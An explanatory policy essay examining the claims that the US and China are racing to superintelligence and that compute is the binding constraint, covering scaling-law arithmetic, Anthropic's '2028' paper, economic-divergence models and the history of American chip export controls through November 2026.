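# The US-China AI Race and the Claim That Compute Is the Binding Constraint

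## The race claim and the compute claim

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Two claims recur, often together, in most writing about their competition. The race claim is that the United States and China are racing to build the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The compute claim is that computing power, or "compute", now limits who gets there and when, more than algorithms do. American policy since 2022 has relied on both claims, because withholding advanced chips from China is most useful if China is trying to build superintelligence first and a shortage of chips is what holds it back.

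Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that the White House has used "superintelligence" to mean all kinds of AI since September 2026. An American official who talks about a superintelligence race may therefore mean a race in chatbots, drones or factory software.

### Three contests called a race

In much of the literature, the goal of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarizes, and then questions, the belief behind the race claim, which is that whoever reaches AGI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that lasts and may be permanent. For the race claim to hold, both countries must want to be first to the same thing, each must be adjusting its effort to the other's, and there must be a point after which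 the loser cannot catch up.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. A country six months behind may lose everything in the sprint but only six months in the marathon, so people who agree on the size of a lead can disagree about whether it is trivial or decisive. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* gives the United States a narrow lead in the sprint but places it behind China in the physical industries, where China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, on adoption, and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. They talk about AGI less than Americans do, with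 exceptions such as DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu.

The armed forces have their own AI race. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the line "This transformation is a race", which refers to integrating commercial AI into the military. A country could win or lose that race with existing models. Kahl and Mitre identify two further races, one to supply the rest of the world with chips, models and standards, and a "race to the bottom" in which both sides cut corners on safety.

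Evidence for one of these contests is weak evidence for another. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recount. The release showed that a Chinese laboratory was close behind, but the model's test scores could not show what the Chinese government wanted from such models.

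### Either claim could be true alone

The race claim would be true and the compute claim false if both governments were racing to build superintelligence but the decisive step were a training method that ran well on chips both already had. Theft could have a similar effect. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the trained models, copy the methods behind them, or distil them by training its own models on their outputs.

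Even if nobody in China cared about superintelligence, American laboratories would still want more chips than they could get, and more chips would still help them reach superintelligence sooner. Brookings describes a situation fairly close to this, in which Chinese companies cannot match American spending on compute, and the shortage is one reason they compete on efficiency instead. If that is right, the compute claim is slight evidence against the race claim, since a country short of chips has reason to compete at something else.

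The compute claim also covers both who leads the race and when advanced AI is developed, but compute need not determine both. If laboratories copy one another's methods within months, compute may determine who leads, while new algorithms have more effect on the timing. If methods stay secret, a laboratory with fewer chips but better methods could develop advanced AI first, even if chip supply sets the general pace of progress.

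### From leverage to constraint

The compute claim predates the chip controls. In a 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described AI competition as a "simple technical triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. Policymakers gave plenty of attention to data and algorithms, and China did well in both, but they treated computing power as a dull commodity, although the article called it "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

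The claim that compute gives leverage is weaker than the claim that it is the binding constraint. Customs officers can stop chips at a port but not published ideas, so compute might be the easiest input to withhold even if another input limits progress more. By 2026 some writers were making the stronger claim. Elly Rostoum wrote in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that "compute is the binding constraint on frontier capability," and also urged Washington to keep China short of chips.

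The triad is still an accurate list of inputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes progress at the frontier to compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute depends on chips and electricity, and algorithmic advances depend on researchers. Pretraining, the first stage of training a leading model, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

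The two countries have these inputs in very different proportions. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that America has roughly seven times as much compute as China; Parrack estimates nine times. Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States has added about 200. Wang says China also has more researchers. But many Chinese researchers move to America, partly because they get more compute there, so an advantage in one input can help a country gain another.

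### Where the compute goes

A laboratory uses compute for the final training run that produces a released model, for earlier experiments, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users or do work. Public discussion tends to focus on the final run, which accounts for the smaller part of research spending, according to a comparison of three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of money, with wide error bars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the computation was probably higher.

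Inference takes a large part of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute.

The compute claim is hard to defend if it refers to the size of one training run. It is more plausible if it refers to a company's whole fleet of chips, since a company with more chips can try more ideas before it commits to one and can serve more customers afterwards. These uses of compute are also becoming harder to separate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, do better with more compute during inference. And when AI agents do part of a laboratory's research, inference contributes to developing the next model. However, a follower can use less compute on research by skipping many of the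 experiments that failed for others. Denain and Wu found this effect in MiniMax's figures but not in Z.ai's.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and estimate it with a short formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

In the estimate *C* ≈ 6*ND*, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The estimate leaves out a usually small number of operations that depends on how much text the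 model reads at once. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts the active ones.

DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for its training compute. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need a model of roughly 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

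Researchers usually measure the benefit of more compute by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of model size, of data and of compute, as long as the other inputs are not the limit. The gains are regular but small. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and by their formula, a tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 11%.

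Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla, put model size and data into one equation:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because several different words could often come next in a text. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) equates *E* with the entropy of natural text. The term with *N* is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with *D* is the penalty for limited data. *A* and *B* set how large these penalties are to begin with, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

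The team's published numbers were inaccurate because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a chart and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, whereas the published equation implied about 70.

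These scaling laws are curves fitted to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), tiny models that learned to predict random walks on a random graph followed power laws even though the data contained none. Loss is only a proxy for ability, and a given drop in loss does not translate into a fixed gain in mathematics or programming.

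### Two constraints at once

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. OpenAI was already measuring it in 2020, as the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a better method halves the compute needed for a result, efficiency has doubled, and a laboratory with the same chips can behave as though it had twice as many. Researchers call the product effective compute:

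$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

A binding constraint is an input that would speed progress if it alone increased. In a recipe with fixed proportions, only the scarcest ingredient is the binding constraint. A baker with ten eggs and no flour gains nothing from an eleventh egg. When one input can partly replace another, several inputs are binding at once.

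The Chinchilla equation gives a numerical example of this. The calculation starts with Chinchilla's size and data, uses the corrected values, and divides any extra effective compute evenly between a larger model and more text.

| Case | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.974 |
| Twice the chips | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.956 |
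| Better algorithms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.956 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.940 |

More chips and better algorithms each help without the other, so both are binding constraints at the starting point. Data can be a binding constraint too. If the laboratory cannot find more than 1.4 trillion tokens, then according to the equation, the loss stays above 1.892 however large the model grows.

"Compute, not algorithms" therefore has to be a claim about degree, based on which input is harder to double and how much each doubling helps. Training compute has lately grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two- to sixfold a year for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 70% of the yearly growth in effective compute if algorithmic efficiency grows twofold, and a little under half if it grows sixfold. The report's evidence is thus compatible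 with either input having contributed more.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency oversimplifies how the two combine. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and that some improvements save more compute at large scale than at small scale. A lab with few chips cannot get the full benefit of those scale-dependent improvements.

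Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Laboratories with few chips may try to compete through better ideas, but *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, points out that they need experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale. Extra compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That is close to a square-root relation, under which a fourfold advantage in chips would only double the speed of research, though that would still be a large advantage.

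### How fast training compute has grown

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. They wrote that if the trend continued, the largest models in 2030 would train on roughly 3,000 times as much compute, and that forecasts suggest a 125-fold increase is possible by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data.

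Newer figures show the same growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, a rise of about 10,000-fold. Companies increased compute by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better processors, and the cost of a training run rose about 3.5-fold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies do not always disclose their training compute, so there may be larger runs.

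Some models don't fit the trend. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats this exception as temporary. Grok 4 is a harder case for a simple version of the compute claim. Its pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suggested reason, given in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made.

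Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for the computing power used in frontier training. As long as that gap lasts, the largest training runs must either use a growing share of the world's chips or run for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

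## Anthropic's 2028 paper and the case for winning on compute

The fullest statement of the two claims together is *2028* (2026), a policy paper for Washington from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It came out on 14 May, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip exports. The Decoder, in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, thought the timing was deliberate.

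The argument has four premises. Frontier AI will shift the balance of power between countries. Whoever leads in it will set the rules for its use. Compute decides who leads. And policy can preserve or even widen the lead in compute that the United States and its allies have now.

### The argument and its two futures

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic argues that AI may remove that limit. It also expects governments to deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Its best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software weaknesses and chain them into an attack. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model before any American lab did, the Chinese state would have had first use of it.

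Anthropic credits China with excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says the country lacks chips and the money to pay for them. It argues that more compute has produced most past gains in capability, and that talent, data and algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It says Chinese laboratories have stayed within several months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. If Washington closes those routes, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

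The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, one with that policy and one without it. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China gets the capabilities that American laboratories release in 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and the United States can negotiate with China from a position of strength. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by a few months. China adopts AI faster in its economy and military, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI from their data centres to much of the world. To get the first outcome, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, more money to enforce them, action against distillation, and support for American AI exports.

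Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers to describe an ongoing contest over model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the economic transition. But it also calls the contest for leadership "in large part a race for compute" and expects people to look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity". This urgency does not fit well with the idea of an ongoing contest, in which a country that wasted 2026 could still catch up later. The urgency makes sense only if lost ground becomes very hard to recover after some point, probably soon.

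### What a lead is worth

The idea of such a point is older than the paper. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), writing that a temporary lead could perhaps become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

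In September 2026 Amodei called on American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked what the lead was in, how large it was, how long it would last and how it would turn into power. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Military drones need minerals, components, trained engineers and supply lines, which a better model doesn't supply by itself. Bauschard also noted that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet treats it as an obedient tool whenever he discusses China.

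The best answer to "lead in what?" is cyber attack and defence, because a new model can have effects there without anyone first building a factory. Bauschard accepts that a cyber capability that rivals could not counter would be a serious advantage. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, which is some evidence that a lead of months can matter in this field. That benefit was defensive, though, and required only a temporary lead, long enough for defenders to repair their software before an attacker had a similar model.

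Outside software, the evidence favours a slower process. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a two-year window matters much less, and the risk that export controls push China to build its own chip industry matters more. One reader replied that Ding had barely considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next AI. That objection is reasonable, and events since have strengthened it, but Ding's history is mostly about how armed forces reorganise, which faster research does not accomplish.

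Even a reorganised army would face old limits. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no rational government would attempt a disarming strike on a nuclear power, since a single surviving missile could do intolerable damage. On a conventional battlefield, each side would quickly attack whatever gave the other an edge, as both sides do with drones in Ukraine. The advantage would therefore depend on how fast a country could replace its losses. The United States also failed in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

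A country might instead gain its advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Forethought considers what happens if AGI makes growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, because output can then buy more AI labour, which produces more output. The larger economy would grow faster, and the gap would widen without limit. But the rest of the world can trade and grow as one bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Other countries can also copy the leader's technology, which weakens its advantage even more. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would most likely begin with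 export controls on chips.

Few people have studied this step from capability to power. In September, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that achieving AGI gets far more attention than how AGI would affect US-China competition, and commended a report by Jacob Stokes on that subject (CNAS 2026). In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) at RAND modelled a leader and a follower that differ in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware. The follower catches up by copying, but the leader pulls away if better AI speeds up AI research, if use generates data that improves the models, or if profits pay for ever more chips.

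Sytsma ran a model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly capital adjusts, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When AI-assisted research drove the divergence, the median time to the hundredfold gap was about ten years, though some runs took only three, according to the summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, and it measures income, not military power. If these results hold, a 12- to 24-month lead in 2028 would not be decisive in itself but could grow into a decisive one, with years left for the follower to respond.

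The follower's response is itself a danger. In Sytsma's simulations, a weak early attempt to slow the leader worked better than a strong late one. Chinese leaders who believed an AI lead would give a decisive advantage would therefore have a reason to act early, and Bauschard cites a warning that they might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the advanced chips that the American lead depends on. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar effect on the US side. In RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have bypassed the US government's normal processes.

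### Who sets the rules

The paper offers the least support for its premise that the leader sets the rules, and one of its own scenarios counts against it. In that scenario, China wins influence abroad with second-tier models that are cheap and run on local hardware. The rules would then depend more on distribution than on intelligence, although Anthropic ranks intelligence as the most important front.

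Ding objects that there are more than two possible futures. Chinese models keeping pace would not necessarily entrench repression around the world, just as the Internet did not bring democracy to countries that did not want it. The world also does not divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. For example, Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

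Some people would not welcome American rules either. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wrote in a September 2026 post, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be trusted to provide it. Liu admits to being in an "arms race", but one between companies, whose models would advance even if Liu stopped working.

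Anthropic's case is stronger on safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead, but they aren't evidence that a longer lead would make American laboratories more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with one another if they had a two-year lead over China. Ding adds that stricter chip controls could damage the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

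### Why compute ranks above algorithms

Anthropic ranks compute first because it regards better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". They are a function of compute because laboratories need chips to run the experiments that find them, and a multiplier because they raise effective compute. Amodei adds that companies spend the savings from a better method on a better model, so the demand for chips does not fall.

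If one laboratory has ten chips and another has one, and both double their efficiency, the larger still has ten times as much effective compute. But if only the smaller one finds the improvement, its disadvantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. So algorithms can substitute for compute. Anthropic can defend only the narrower claim that the laboratory with more chips will usually find more of the improvements.

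The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reached the same ranking a year earlier with a different argument. *Why America Wins*, its 2025 defence of that scenario, explains the American advantage "in a word: compute". The main reason it gives is that algorithmic secrets leak. Companies read one another's papers, study one another's models and hire one another's researchers, so no country can keep a large lead in methods, and the advantage comes from chips.

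This reason is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. If methods leak quickly, a compute advantage cannot compound into a lasting algorithmic one, because the follower gets the discoveries without running the experiments. If methods don't leak, China could keep a breakthrough to itself. The country with more chips has the advantage under both accounts, but its lead grows only under Anthropic's.

*Why America Wins* also answers two common objections, about China's energy and its talent. China has far more energy, but data centres need power only for the chips they have, and the group expects the United States to find enough power by 2027 or 2028. The group doubts that China has more talent, since America recruits from the whole world, and adds that compute limits what talent can do. In its model, near-superintelligent AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000, and each worker is as productive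 as the best human researchers, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because the number of chips for experiments doesn't grow. The group says a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in researchers "barely even registers" on that scale.

That conclusion is premature, because talent is not negligible by the group's own numbers. If research speed follows a power law in the number of researchers, a 25-fold gain from a 1,000-fold increase implies an exponent of about 0.47. Two to four times as many researchers would then work 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, and the top of that range matches Parrack's estimate for 3.5 times the compute. The real figure could be lower, because the AI workers in the model are better as well as more numerous, or higher, because the first extra researchers tend to help more than the last.

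The group's more important concession is that if the rapid phase of AI progress does not come until the 2030s, "China will be in a strong position". It expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it became strict. The argument for winning on compute therefore depends partly on when rapid progress comes. Members of the group have since become surer of an early date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Ding is unimpressed by such forecasts and says that people have been predicting AGI in two years since at least 2017.

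### How many months the chips could buy

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. The American fivefold advantage is spread over many companies. In the group's scenario, China pools two thirds of its chips in one national project, which gives the project 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. That company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which trails by three to six months.

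A simple calculation shows what it would take to reach Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and the effective compute of each grows by a factor *g* every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years:

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. The table combines that rate with three cases for algorithmic progress, which are no progress and the low and high ends of the range that Bengio and colleagues cite. The elevenfold row uses an estimate quoted by Anthropic of the American compute advantage under stricter controls.

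| Leader's advantage in compute | No algorithmic progress (*g* = 5) | Efficiency doubles yearly (*g* = 10) | Efficiency grows sixfold yearly (*g* = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 11 times | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |

An elevenfold compute advantage gives a lead of a year or more only if algorithms improve slowly and the advantage holds between the leading projects as well as between the countries. A 24-month lead would require a 25-fold advantage even with no algorithmic progress, and a hundredfold advantage if efficiency doubled every year. The calculation leaves out two factors. Secrecy would lengthen the lead, and AI-assisted research might make the leader improve faster than the follower, which is the possibility Anthropic relies on most. A 12-month lead is plausible without either factor, but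 a 24-month lead is plausible only with at least one of them. If everyone progresses faster, the lead also becomes shorter in months, although more happens in each month.

### Who profits from which answer

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has a direct interest in selling them to China. In April 2025 it announced a $5.5 billion write-down after Washington began requiring licences for such sales; the loss it booked in May was $4.5 billion. Dyos (2025) reports in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that "export control was a failure". On Nvidia's earnings call, according to Fortune (2025), he said the policy falsely assumed that China could not make AI chips.

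Huang went further in April 2026 and denied that compute constrains China. He said that training Mythos took a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, of a kind "abundantly available in China", where fully powered data centres stood empty and companies could combine larger numbers of older chips (The Star, *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue*, 2026). If Huang is right, the controls reduce Nvidia's sales without helping America much.

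Anthropic has a commercial interest in the paper's proposals. Chinese laboratories sell cheaper rivals to Claude, and the proposals would limit their access to chips, stop them from learning from Claude's outputs and promote American AI abroad. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are also easier for American laboratories to buy. Fortune reported that Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", and that Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. But Nvidia is also investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to taking up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from it. Anthropic is therefore arguing against the interests of a supplier and investor, which is a small sign of sincerity.

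China's official press has an interest as well. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized it for advising tougher measures instead of dialogue. The most useful evidence may come from the Chinese executives whom Anthropic quotes. They say a chip shortage is a main limit on their models, and one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". They would like the controls lifted, so they have some reason to exaggerate, but they also have direct experience of trying to train models with the chips that Huang says are abundant.

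## American chip export controls from 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them, with a presumption of refusal. The policy rests on the claim that compute is the binding constraint. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to keep China from technologies that could "modernize its military capabilities". That is a narrower aim than winning a race to superintelligence, but three weeks before the first controls President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

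### Thresholds and the chips made to fit them

Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16). Chips usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the number of bits keeps TPP about the same at either precision.

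The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on an equivalent measure of computing speed and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. It included the second condition because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which matched the computing speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

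The 2023 revision, in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the connection test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also introduced limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop Chinese buyers from combining many small chips instead. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping chips in a lower tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600.

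Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below that lower tier, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Connection (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until late 2023 |
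| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, so it is poor for training and good for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory. If they fill 40 gigabytes, an H20 can generate at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, and an H100 about 84. Data centres answer many users at once, which makes the H100's faster arithmetic more useful, but the H20 is still far more useful than one would expect from its TPP. The thresholds were based on what mattered most for training, and reasoning models later made inference more important.

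### Tools and memory

The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking as well as chip sales. It covered tools for making advanced memory chips, and logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and below. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make these chips. Some of the most important tools are made outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Even before 2022, the Dutch government had not let it ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other advanced chipmaking tools.

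In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply an AI processor with data. The rule covered memory with a bandwidth above two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. It also covered foreign products made with American technology, so it applied to the South Korean companies that make most of this memory. It did not apply to memory already attached to a processor that China could buy, so the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stayed on sale there.

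China can try to make the AI chips it cannot import, but controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many it can produce. Without those controls, the chip thresholds would mostly give Huawei a protected market.

### Sales stopped, allowed and stopped again

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for exports to China of the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Three months later it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But by then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about suspected security flaws in the chip and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

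President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* implemented this in January 2026. Officials would now review license applications for the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips case by case, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit.

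Exporters must also certify that American customers have enough chips, and that Chinese orders will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. These conditions would serve no purpose unless compute were scarce in America too, and they give American laboratories priority.

Nvidia eventually sold China H200-generation chips, known as Hopper, in quantity. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter but had now stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described the halt as a threat to the licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia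 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". As of early December 2026, an American company may still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia, the main supplier, is not shipping any.

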